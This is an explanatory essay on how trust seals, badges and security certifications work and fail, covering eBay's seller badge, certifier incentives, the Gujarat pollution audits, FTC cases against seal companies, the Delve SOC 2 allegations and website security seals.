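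Edelman cites a study of comparison-shopping sites in which Michael Baye and John Morgan found that merchants with seals could also charge higher prices without losing customers. But in Özpolat and Jank's data, displaying more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase.

These studies show that seals influence shoppers, but not whether shoppers understand them. *Security Education against Phishing* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2012) examined this in a laboratory study with 36 experienced online shoppers. Each had £60 to spend on a festival ticket and five minutes to choose among six websites. Participants kept whatever they saved on the ticket, unless they picked a fraudulent site. Afterwards the researchers asked them what had affected their choice, without suggesting answers.

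Thirteen of the 36 participants mentioned logos, and none of the thirteen could explain why a logo made a site trustworthy. The most popular was "VeriSign Secured". Six people trusted it because they had seen it on other sites they trusted, but did not know what it stood for. Three took the logos of credit card companies as a sign that a shop was real. Only two participants checked whether any logo was a working link or showed a valid certificate or registration number.

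The study shows that these shoppers had no way to tell a real seal from a copied image, and that hardly any of them tried. It also supports Edelman's account of borrowed reputation, since people trusted the VeriSign logo because of the other sites that carried it. It cannot show that logos led anyone to a fraud, because all six websites were copies of legitimate retailers' sites.

Eighteen participants, half of the total, had a tool that marked each site green, yellow, red or grey according to whether it had passed an authenticity check. Ten of them chose a green site, compared with five of the 18 without the tool. Kirlappos and Sasse report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.03), although a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.09. All eight tool users who chose a yellow or grey site said the possible saving had tempted them. *The Value of User-Visible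 Internet Cryptography* (Brooke and Paige, 2018) cites another 2012 paper by Kirlappos and co-authors, which argues that trust seals are ineffective and that software should verify a site's authenticity automatically. The ticket experiment suggests that automatic checks would help some shoppers, but not those who are tempted enough by a bargain.

Surveys also suggest that people go by familiarity. The Australian university QUT found in *Trustmarks* that recognition of seals had risen significantly over three years while knowledge of them remained limited. The Baymard Institute, which studies how people use online shops, asked which seals made people feel most secure. Seals from McAfee, BBB and TRUSTe took second to fourth place. Apart from Norton's, the seals connected with encryption scored rather low, although they are the ones that suggest a payment form is technically protected.

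However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of seals on automated investment advisers, suggests that a seal may influence people's behaviour without changing the trust they report, though it describes its results as ambiguous. If seals do have this effect, questionnaires would underestimate how much they matter.

There is also evidence that some people do learn. In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins and colleagues found that people became sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or the certifier lacked credibility. Sceptical participants were more likely to think the website was trying to manipulate them, trusted it less and felt less protected. The researchers argue that earlier studies overstated seals' effectiveness because they tended to use well-known seals and present them favourably.

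This result weakens the idea that all users are naive. But a shopper at a checkout usually sees only the badge, and nothing to suggest that the certifier is careless. People who read about certification are the most likely to know about a certifier's failures, and a seal can remain profitable without those readers.

### When eBay raised its threshold

The best evidence that a badge can identify better participants comes from eBay. Its seller badge is a platform endorsement, not a third-party certificate, but eBay once made it much harder to get, which let researchers study the effect of stricter requirements.

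Before the change, eBay displayed a "Powerseller" badge for sellers with enough sales, at least 98% positive feedback and an average of at least 4.6 out of 5 on more detailed ratings. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) reports an eBay director as saying that buyers took this badge as an endorsement by eBay. They therefore bought more from Powersellers, although Powersellers had little incentive to give great service. The programme also rewarded sales volume, which sellers sometimes pursued at their customers' expense.

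In September 2009, eBay replaced the badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. Sellers still had to meet the old requirements, but they also had to keep poor ratings and buyers' complaints under 0.5% of transactions, or to fewer than two. Only eBay could see the complaints, and it had not used them for the badge before. The average share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

Hui and colleagues explain the likely effects with a model in which some sellers always give good service, some always give bad service, and strategic sellers give medium service unless the extra effort of giving good service is profitable. Suppose good, medium and bad service are worth 3, 2 and 1 to buyers, and good and strategic sellers are equally common among those with a badge. If medium service is enough for the badge, no strategic seller makes the extra effort. Buyers then pay 2.5, the average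 value, to sellers with the badge and 1 to the rest.

If only good service earns the badge, buyers pay badged sellers 3. Some strategic sellers now make the effort, because the badge is worth more than the effort costs them. The others lose the badge and join the bad sellers. This raises the average quality of sellers without a badge, so their price rises to between 1 and 2. The model therefore predicts higher prices for sellers who keep the badge and for those who never had it, and lower prices only for those who lose it.

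To test this, the researchers used eBay's records for about 400 product categories. In each, they calculated the share of badged sellers who would fail the new rules, which ranged from under 10% to as much as 50%. They then compared outcomes in the categories that lost a large share of their badged sellers with outcomes in those that lost few. They measured a seller's quality by dividing positive ratings by all transactions, so that a customer who left no rating counted against the seller. They could not use ordinary feedback scores because half of all sellers had 100% positive ratings.

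Prices moved as the model predicted. Between the three months before the change and the three months after, prices relative to the same product's average rose by about 2.7% for sellers who had no badge before or after and by about 5.4% for those who kept theirs. They fell by about 0.6% for those who lost it. Trust in the badge cannot explain all of this, since eBay also ranked Top Rated Sellers higher in its search results.

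More importantly for someone reading the badge, the sellers who kept it had been better than those who lost it, so the new threshold did take the badge from weaker sellers. The quality of new sellers also rose more in categories where more sellers lost the badge. An additional 10% loss of badges was associated with a 0.64% rise in new sellers' quality in the first three months, and most of this effect remained in the second half of the year.

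Some existing sellers also improved. Those who lost the badge and regained it within three months raised their quality significantly, while those who stayed without it showed no significant improvement in the first six months. This comparison is partly circular, because a seller generally had to do better to get the badge back. Still, the improvement lasted into the second half of the year. Hui and colleagues conclude that only a small number of existing sellers changed their behaviour, and that much of the improvement among new sellers came from which ones decided to enter. Self-selection mattered a great deal, as it did with TRUSTe, but here the badge encouraged better sellers to enter.

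The researchers checked their method by repeating the analysis around dates when eBay had not changed the badge, and found no significant effects. They also roughly estimated what buyers gained in auctions by taking the difference between the winner's highest bid and the price paid, which rose by about 2% on average after the change. The gains were largest in categories where many sellers had held the old badge or where many transactions had gone badly.

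An earlier eBay study by Elfenbein and co-authors, summarised by Hui and colleagues, found that a badge was more valuable when fewer sellers had one and when competition was stronger. This gives good sellers a reason to want a high threshold. It also makes a strict badge more attractive to bad sellers who can get it, so a certifier that raises its standards must also get better at catching cheats.

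### What separates the two outcomes

The eBay badge differed from the TRUSTe seal mainly in the source of its evidence. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, while eBay had its own records of sales, ratings and complaints. eBay checked sellers against the same rules every month, so a bad seller could not improve its chances of getting a badge by being especially eager for one. But even an honest new seller cannot qualify without a record, so the lack of a badge is weak evidence about a newcomer.

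A badge can be a good sign even when applying for it is voluntary, as BBBOnLine's privacy seal appears to have been. A site that lives by deceiving its customers would struggle to build the complaints record that BBB required. Spence's argument depends on requirements like this, which are harder for bad applicants to meet than for good ones.

Guarantees, one of the remedies Akerlof discussed, could have a similar effect. A certifier that compensates customers when a certified shop cheats them has a financial reason to turn bad shops away. But TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. The buySAFE seal came with a guarantee, but it covered only certain losses up to fixed limits and would not have compensated anyone for spam.

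Careful readers alone can't make a badge reliable. Buyers on eBay trusted Powersellers too much, and the badge improved because eBay changed the rules, not because buyers stopped believing in it. Dishonest applicants also want a badge because readers trust it. The badge will tend to go to better applicants if the certifier can observe the conduct that readers care about and bad applicants expect to fail or soon lose the badge. If applicants mostly vouch for themselves and lose little by being refused, the badge will attract those who make the most from each person they deceive.

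## How certifiers are paid and how that changes their verdicts

A certifier usually gives up money when it refuses an applicant. Because it decides how closely to examine applicants and what to do about the faults it finds, it may earn more by examining them less closely and overlooking faults. This incentive affects the second factor of the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good and bad applicants pass.

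### The price of a refusal

Take a certifier that, like TRUSTe, earns a fee, F, for each approval and nothing for a refusal. Examining an applicant costs it c and always reveals whether the applicant is bad. If a share b of applicants are bad, a careful certifier's average profit per applicant is

(1 − b) × F − c

A careless certifier approves everyone without looking. It collects F every time, but each bad approval has a probability d of coming to light, and the certifier then loses L in damages, fines and future business. Its average profit is

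F − b × d × L

The careful certifier does better if

d × L > F + c / b

Suppose F is $5,000, as in the earlier example, an examination costs $2,000, and one applicant in ten is bad. The right-hand side is then $25,000. If one in 50 bad approvals is discovered, each discovery must cost the certifier more than $1.25 million for careful examination to be profitable.

In this example, $5,000 of the $25,000 comes from the lost fee, and the other $20,000 is the cost of examining ten applicants to find a bad one. Paying the certifier for every examination, whatever the result, would therefore remove only a fifth of the temptation, because the certifier could still save money by not examining applicants. A certifier that has already found a fault gains only the $5,000 by approving the applicant anyway, so it is easier to keep honest than one that can still skip the examinations.

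Many certifiers charge for the examination itself, and American accountants may not let their examination fee depend on the result. But an applicant that fails can hire another certifier next year. If the client would otherwise have brought in $25,000 of profit over the following years, the certifier loses that profit by refusing the certificate, and the right-hand side becomes $25,000 + $20,000 = $45,000. Auditors may not decide on certificates for companies they audited, but this rule does not remove the incentive to approve, because the auditor and the person who decides work for the same firm.

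Certifiers could charge readers instead of applicants. Investors paid for credit ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issue bonds. Ratings are hard to sell to readers because readers can share them for free, but an applicant will pay to have its badge seen by as many people as possible.

### How little a certifier need reveal

A certifier can also profit without giving a false verdict, by setting a low standard. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a certifier that chooses what to reveal about sellers who know their own quality. He proved that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

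In a simplified example, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay exactly what they expect the quality to be. The certifier gives a certificate to every seller who pays and reveals nothing else. If buyers assume the worst of a seller without a certificate, that seller gets 0, while a seller with one gets the average, 0.5. Every seller will therefore pay up to 0.5 for a certificate, so the certifier can take all the sellers' revenue even though buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificates.

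The certifier would earn much less by reporting each seller's exact quality. The most profitable fee is then 0.25, and only sellers above 0.5 pay it. Buyers pay the uncertified sellers their average quality, which is also 0.25. A seller of quality 0.5 therefore ends up with 0.25 whether or not it buys certification. The certifier collects 0.25 from half of the sellers, or 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing. Exact reports drive away the weaker sellers, who would rather share in the average. The certifier has a reason to exclude only products that are worse than useless to buyers, because these lower the average, and this is why it sets a minimal standard.

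The argument holds only if buyers treat a missing certificate as a very bad sign. That is realistic where large customers demand a certificate from every supplier, but not for the TRUSTe seal, which most good websites lacked.

*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that Lizzeri's certifier is hard to corrupt, since nobody needs to bribe it for a certificate that reveals nothing. It also notes that if producers can choose how much to invest in quality, the certificate has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. Otherwise, buyers would get worse products as well as no information.

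A simple pass mark does not necessarily signal profiteering, however. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically keep the exact results behind a pass/fail label confidential. The paper argues that this can leave the public better informed, because middling producers who would avoid an exact grade are willing to apply for a pass. Readers cannot tell from the pass mark alone which explanation applies.

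### Competition and shopping around

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the simplified market, the best seller pays 0.5 for a certificate that brings in 0.5, so it gains nothing. A rival certifier could charge 0.3 to report the seller's exact quality, leaving the seller with 0.7. Once the best sellers switch, the average quality of those who stay falls, and the next best have a reason to switch too.

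This result depends on certifiers keeping to the rules they announce. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro dropped that assumption in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, a rating agency can give a bond a better rating than it deserves. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take published ratings at face value. The agency weighs the fee against the damage to its reputation if the bond later fails. Inflated ratings are more likely when many investors are trusting and failures are rare, as is typical in a boom.

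Competition can make matters worse in this model, because an issuer with two agencies can buy just the more favourable opinion. One agency's refusal to give a favourable opinion also protects investors less, because the issuer may get one from the other agency.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that ratings shopping can mislead readers even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate, and the issuer looks at several and discloses the best. The estimates are close together for simple assets, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but they differ more for complex assets, which makes the published ratings too high on average. Adding more agencies increases the bias.

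The same thing happens with a pass/fail badge. Suppose that several certifiers use tests like the strict one in the earlier example, which passes 95% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones. Suppose also that the certifiers' errors are independent, and that an applicant who fails with one certifier tries the next.

| Certifiers an applicant will try | Good applicants who get a badge | Bad applicants who get a badge | Ratio |
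|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 19.0% | 5.3 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41.0% | 2.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65.1% | 1.5 |

The badge has lost most of its value, even though no single certifier has become less strict. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many times an applicant had failed, but badges don't show failed attempts.

Car inspections provide some evidence that certifiers respond to such pressure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers choose who tests their car. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that as Fitch gained market share,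 the ratings issued by its two larger rivals rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both suggest that competition on leniency can outweigh the benefit that Lizzeri described.

### What holds a certifier back

Reputation is the most obvious restraint on certifiers, but it works only if readers learn about bad approvals, and many do not. The reputation may also belong to the standard rather than the certifier. Most people who see "ISO 27001", an information-security standard, never learn which firm did the audit, so a lax firm can keep its fees while its competitors bear most of the damage to the standard's name.

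Liability can make a bad approval expensive for the certifier even if readers never notice who was responsible. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine used disclaimers to avoid it, but accountants are more exposed. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that the profession's code allows an accountant to be held liable for false claims made on the accountant's behalf. It also quotes a practitioner who says people should report to the state board of accountancy any firms that don't follow the standards. But somebody first has to discover the problem and pursue it.

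Accreditation makes it harder for a certifier to operate with no procedures at all, but the accreditation body sees only a sample of the certifier's work. It also usually charges the certifier for its services, so fees may influence its verdicts too.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater and reported the readings to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

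Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others with the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
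- Independent technicians revisited some of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these checks showed their readings to be.

The technicians made similar visits to some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the truth in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the real figure was 59%. If every plant they reported was really over the limit, about 88% of violators passed (52 of every 59). Even if every compliant plant passed, compliant plants were only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as violators, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report.

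Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. Incompetence therefore cannot explain most of the false readings, because these auditors measured pollution correctly when it was in their interest.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the drop at the heaviest polluters. A plant that could no longer count on a favorable report had a reason to pollute less. Some eBay sellers similarly improved when the badge became harder to get.

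Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. In the model above, random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. Repeat measurements make a bad report more likely to be caught, and paying for accuracy increases the money an auditor stands to lose from one. Under this model, central payment alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could still have taken the fee and made up the readings.

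The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limits. If a voluntary certifier adopted the same system, its weaker applicants might go to a more lenient competitor. Its own badge would improve, but readers would also have to recognise the competitor's less reliable one.

### Scanners that passed a faulty shop

Gujarat's auditors had to visit a factory and take measurements. Software now does many security checks, so each one costs the certifier very little, but applicants still choose who performs it. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card details to meet a common security standard, and many online shops must have an approved company scan their websites regularly.

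Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested six such scanners in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). They had the scanners examine BuggyCart, an online shop they built so that they could insert 35 security flaws related to the standard. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities.

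Because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves, nobody could object, as TRUSTe did to Edelman, that they were measuring something the certifier had never promised to check. The test can't show why the scanners missed the flaws. A scanner that reports more faults makes more work for its customers and may lose them to a more lenient one, but some flaws are also hard to detect from outside.

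However, technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also wrote a lightweight scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They did not establish how many of these sites held a certificate, but a simple tool could evidently detect many violations from outside.

### The FTC's cases against two seal companies

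The FTC has taken action against two seal companies for claiming checks they had not made. In 2010 it settled with ControlScan, which sold website seals with names such as "Verified Secure" and "Business Background Reviewed". According to the FTC's complaint, ControlScan gave seals to sites with little or no verification of their privacy and security practices. The seals also displayed the current date, which suggested a daily check, but ControlScan did not check the sites daily and reviewed some only once. The settlement included a $750,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. ControlScan's founder separately gave up $102,000.

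TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year, but in 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying members whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. It agreed to pay $200,000.

Both cases were about skipped examinations, the larger temptation in the model, and neither accused the company of knowingly approving a bad site. The penalties were also low. TRUSTe paid an average of less than $200 for each missed recertification, far below its highest annual fee. It also rarely revoked a seal, so neither TRUSTe nor its members seem to have had much to fear from an overdue review.

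### The Delve affair

In 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up, of arranging security audits that involved almost no checking. Delve denies this. The dispute is mostly about SOC 2, a type of report designed by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A company describes its systems and its "controls", the measures it takes to keep data safe. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls and gives its opinion. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period of months. Many companies advertise their SOC 2 report with a badge, although it is not technically a certification, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, published in the Journal of Accountancy.

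Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits and offers them a choice of auditors from its network. This can give an auditor a stronger reason to be lenient than an ordinary client would, because an auditor that failed Delve's customers might lose all future referrals from Delve. Journal of Accountancy warns more generally that accountants' independence may come into question if they agree to unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform that refers clients to them has promised those clients a favourable outcome.

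The accusations appeared in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long pseudonymous post by an employee of a former customer, with help from people at other customers. The author says Delve's salespeople first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included. The platform let customers accept, with a click, ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. Delve also allegedly told the author that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. If that was true, good and bad applicants passed at the same rate, the second factor was 1, and the audit report showed only that a company had applied.

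The main evidence is a set of leaked draft reports. In December 2025, an anonymous email told Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their reports had been publicly accessible. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak. In a Corporate Compliance Insights opinion piece, the head of another software vendor summarised the finding as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical. The narrower finding in DeepDelver's post is that particular sentences, some ungrammatical or meaningless, appeared in 492 or 493 of the reports. These sentences came from the section in which a company describes itself, which the auditor does not write, and a shared template could be an innocent explanation for them.

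The auditors gave the same test results in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing verb. In every report, they also wrote that they could not test one control because the company had made no significant changes to key people or roles during the period. Even if 95% of companies go three months without such a change, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 1 in 590,000. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in a description of its business.

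These were drafts, so an auditor could have tested the controls later and corrected the text. DeepDelver says that the published reports it compared with their drafts had the same wording apart from the auditor's signature, and gives two companies as examples. If the same is true of the other reports, either the auditors did not test the controls or they did not report what they found.

According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve first responded publicly on 20 March, two days after the post. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it does not issue reports and that "independent, licensed auditors" test the controls and issue every final report. It says customers may bring their own auditor. It also says that reports look alike because many companies use the same controls, and that the auditors supply the templates. It describes the minutes and policies as starting points for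 customers to edit.

Common controls would explain why hundreds of reports list the same measures and even the same tests, but not why every auditor reached the same conclusion about events inside a different company. The response does not discuss those 259 conclusions. Even if the auditors supplied the templates, which would make them more responsible, the reports would be no more informative.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the head of Delve, later apologised to customers on the company's behalf. He wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. It was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation that interacted with audits, and was offering all active customers free re-audits. He did not admit to faking anything. He said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its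 data for a smear campaign, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots. How the leaker got the documents matters for deciding who broke the law, but does not change what they contain.

The customers were partly responsible too. The customer who wrote the post admits to adopting policies known to be inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long, and to staying silent when Delve's software gave a potential client false answers about security. Many of the large companies this customer was selling to ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked for the results of the penetration test, which had never taken place, and some of those deals fell through.

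According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly removed Delve from its directory, which was a business decision rather than a finding of fact. The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against members who broke professional standards but reports no conclusion. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, reports that customers or others affected filed a class action naming Delve in a Californian federal court on 21 April 2026, but the suit's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

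### LiteLLM's certificates

The dispute drew more attention after malware that stole login details got into LiteLLM's software in March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source project that lets software developers use many AI models through one interface, and the malware apparently got in through other software it relied on. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's website described the company as certified to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. Both certifications came through Delve, according to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*.

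The attack is weak evidence that the certificates were worthless. Companies with properly audited controls also get hacked, and neither certification guarantees that every release is free of malware. To judge Delve by its customers' security, one would need to know how often they suffered such attacks compared with similar companies that had used other auditors. The leaked reports are much better evidence about the audits, because they bear directly on whether anyone checked the controls.

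## Narrow scope, old checks and false badges

A badge can mislead people even if its holder is honest and the certifier did what it promised. People may assume that the certifier checked more than it did, or that a check from two years ago still holds. A certifier can also do its best with tools that miss most faults, and some badges were not issued by any certifier.

### What the padlock covers

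For many years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of every website that used HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a site and its visitors. An HTTPS site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue them. Most sites have the simplest kind, which only requires the owner to prove control of the domain name. The padlock therefore meant that outsiders could not read the traffic and that the visitor had reached the real owner of the address shown.

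A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's web address owns that address, and can get a certificate for it without lying. Customers who enter their passwords on the site send them to the fraudster over an encrypted connection.

Phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal passwords or card details, exploited this. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* quotes Google as saying that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS" and so display the padlock. If 95% of phishing sites and all honest sites have one, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Seeing the padlock would then raise the odds that a site is honest from 39:1 to only about 41:1.

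In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants knew what the padlock meant, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. The FBI had warned in 2019 that people should not trust a site just because it had a padlock. In 2023, Google's Chrome browser replaced the padlock with a settings symbol, which does not suggest that a site is trustworthy.

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to give visitors more information. Before issuing one, the certificate authority also links the domain to a legal entity, which takes days or weeks and costs the owner more. Browsers used to display the entity's name and country beside the address. A fake bank should not be able to get a certificate in the real bank's name, so visitors could leave if they noticed that the name was missing.

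But the certificate authority checks who the owner is, not how the owner behaves. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, point out that an EV certificate isn't meant to establish that its holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe. Other researchers had shown that people could obtain one for a misleading company name. Even an accurate name could be confusing, as when the personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

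Thompson and colleagues, all at Google, tested whether anyone used the display. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company names from a random 1% of people using its standard version, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw the names. Each group included millions of installations. If the names made people feel safer, those who could not see them should have left the sites sooner, submitted fewer forms or been less willing to enter their card details.

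Most of these measures did not change. People who saw the names were more likely to click on them to open a box with details of the connection. Hiding the names slightly reduced visits to one of 20 popular sites that the researchers examined separately, but one such result in 20 could easily be chance. In surveys with more than 1,800 participants, the researchers found no evidence that the display affected how comfortable people felt about logging in.

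The experiment used genuine websites, so it imitates an attack in which the fake site looks perfect and has a plausible address. If the address were obviously wrong, a missing name might make some visitors look at the address more closely. Still, the display could protect people only if they noticed its absence, and there was little sign that they did.

Hunt recalls in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that Chrome and Firefox both announced in August 2019 that they would drop the display. The certificates themselves still work, but The Register (2019) quotes the Chrome team's conclusion that the display "does not protect users as intended".

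To avoid a phishing site, a visitor should read the part of the address that the site's owner had to register. In "accounts.google.com" this is "google.com", but in "google.com.example.net" it is "example.net". A visitor can also open the certificate from the browser's address bar and, if it is an EV certificate, find the company's legal name. Neither check shows that the company is honest, so a visitor who doubts that has to look elsewhere, for example at complaints about the company.

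### Certificates for an earlier version

Buyers of security products often get a long document that sets out exactly what the certifier examined, but it describes the product as it was at the time. In an interview for Zorz's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, explained that for a Common Criteria certificate, an accredited laboratory evaluates one version of a product, in one configuration, against security claims that the vendor wrote. A FIPS 140 certificate, she said, covers only the component that does the encryption, not the application around it.

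In a 2024 analysis, Bakhtina's team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about 6 in 10 of these vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. A buyer who relied on the certificate alone would not have known about them.

The figure includes no uncertified products, so it does not show that certified products are less secure than others. About 4 in 10 of the vulnerabilities were already public by the certification date, so the age of the certificate cannot explain them. The vendor may have fixed some of these before the evaluation, and others may have affected only parts of the product that the laboratory did not examine.

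A certificate can become out of date because the product changes or because people learn more about it. An update may introduce a flaw that the laboratory couldn't have found. Someone may also discover a flaw in the version the laboratory examined, so avoiding updates doesn't solve the problem. The customer must then choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that may have no certificate.

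Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone will disclose a serious flaw in a product. The chance of at least one disclosure within three years is then 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. A three-year-old certificate is therefore much weaker evidence than a new one, even if the badge looks the same.

Bakhtina suggests that buyers first check the exact product name and version, the assurance level, the configuration the laboratory evaluated and the list of what it left out. This can take more than an hour, because the documents often run to around 100 pages. They also don't show whether the certificate is still active or what vulnerabilities people have found since. For that, the buyer needs the certification scheme's current list and a public vulnerability database. Bakhtina's laboratory also develops sec-certs, an open-source tool for analysing such certificates.

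### Seals from scanners that miss most flaws

Website security seals have less of this problem because the companies that sell them usually repeat their scans every day or week. But frequent scans don't help much if the scanner can't find the flaws.

*Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten companies that charged between $84 and $2,388 a year for a seal. The researchers found 8,302 websites that used one of these seals, more than a third of them shops. To test whether these sites were more careful than others, they paired 2,238 of them with sites of the same type without a seal, within ten places of them in a popularity ranking. This was a closer match than Edelman had for TRUSTe's members.

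The researchers then looked for nine outward signs of how well each site handled security. Only three differed significantly between the two groups.

| Precaution | Sites with a seal | Sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies that scripts on the page cannot read, and so cannot steal | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Secret codes that stop other sites from submitting forms in a visitor's name | 6.4% | 11.9% |
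| Instructions that control whether other sites may display the page inside their own | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Sites with a seal protected their cookies more often than sites without one, but took the other two precautions less often. The seal was therefore not a reliable sign of a more careful site. However, these precautions are only indirect evidence of security, because a site that lacks one may still have no hole that an attacker could use.

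For more direct evidence, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent at most eight hours on each site and found serious vulnerabilities in seven. At three of the four shops they tested, they could order goods or services at any price. When they sent their request to one certified shop through a form, the apostrophe in the word "don't" caused a database error, which suggested that an attacker could send commands to the database by typing them into the form.

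Nine volunteers out of 1,000 may not be typical, and the researchers did not attack any sites without seals for comparison. The result shows that a site with a seal can have serious flaws, but not that sites with seals have more serious flaws than sites without them.

The researchers also built a shop with 12 deliberate flaws, much like the later BuggyCart experiment with payment-card scanners, and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the companies. Two companies found none of the flaws. They had used tools that look for open network ports and certain files, which are unsuitable for finding flaws in a web shop. The best company found 5 of the 11 flaws it claimed to look for. The twelfth was malware, which not every company scanned for. Three popular scanning programs unconnected with any seal found only 5 or 6 of the 11, so part of the problem is that automated scanning is difficult.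 Seal companies may also make their scanners lenient on purpose, because customers won't tolerate losing a seal to a false alarm.

All eight companies missed the same four of the 12 flaws, so a reader who sees two seals on a site shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios. That would be correct only if the scanners' errors were independent. If both scanners miss the same flaws, the second seal adds little.

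A site's owner could also pass without fixing anything. Each company's scans came from recognisable internet addresses, so the researchers added just two lines to their server's settings to send the scanner to a harmless page instead of the shop, and this worked with every company.

Clicking on a seal usually opens a page on the seal company's website with the date of the last scan and what it covered. A visitor might learn there that the scan left out pages behind a login, which only two of the ten companies could examine. But the page won't show that the scanner is bad at finding flaws. Visitors can only learn that from independent tests of the certifier, which are rare. Even the study by Van Goethem and colleagues would not help anyone choose between seals, because they left the companies' names out of their test results.

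### Seals that disappear

When a scan finds a flaw and the owner doesn't fix it in time, most of the seal companies replace the seal with an invisible image. To visitors, the site then looks like one that never had a seal, but attackers can identify it because the page's code still requests the image from the seal company.

Van Goethem and colleagues showed how much a missing seal can reveal by checking all 8,302 sites every day for two months. The seals of 333 sites disappeared or reappeared, and those of another 189 were invisible throughout. Some owners may have stopped paying. But at three of the companies, the seal and the page behind it looked different for former customers than for customers whose sites had a flaw, so the researchers could identify about 100 sites as probably vulnerable.

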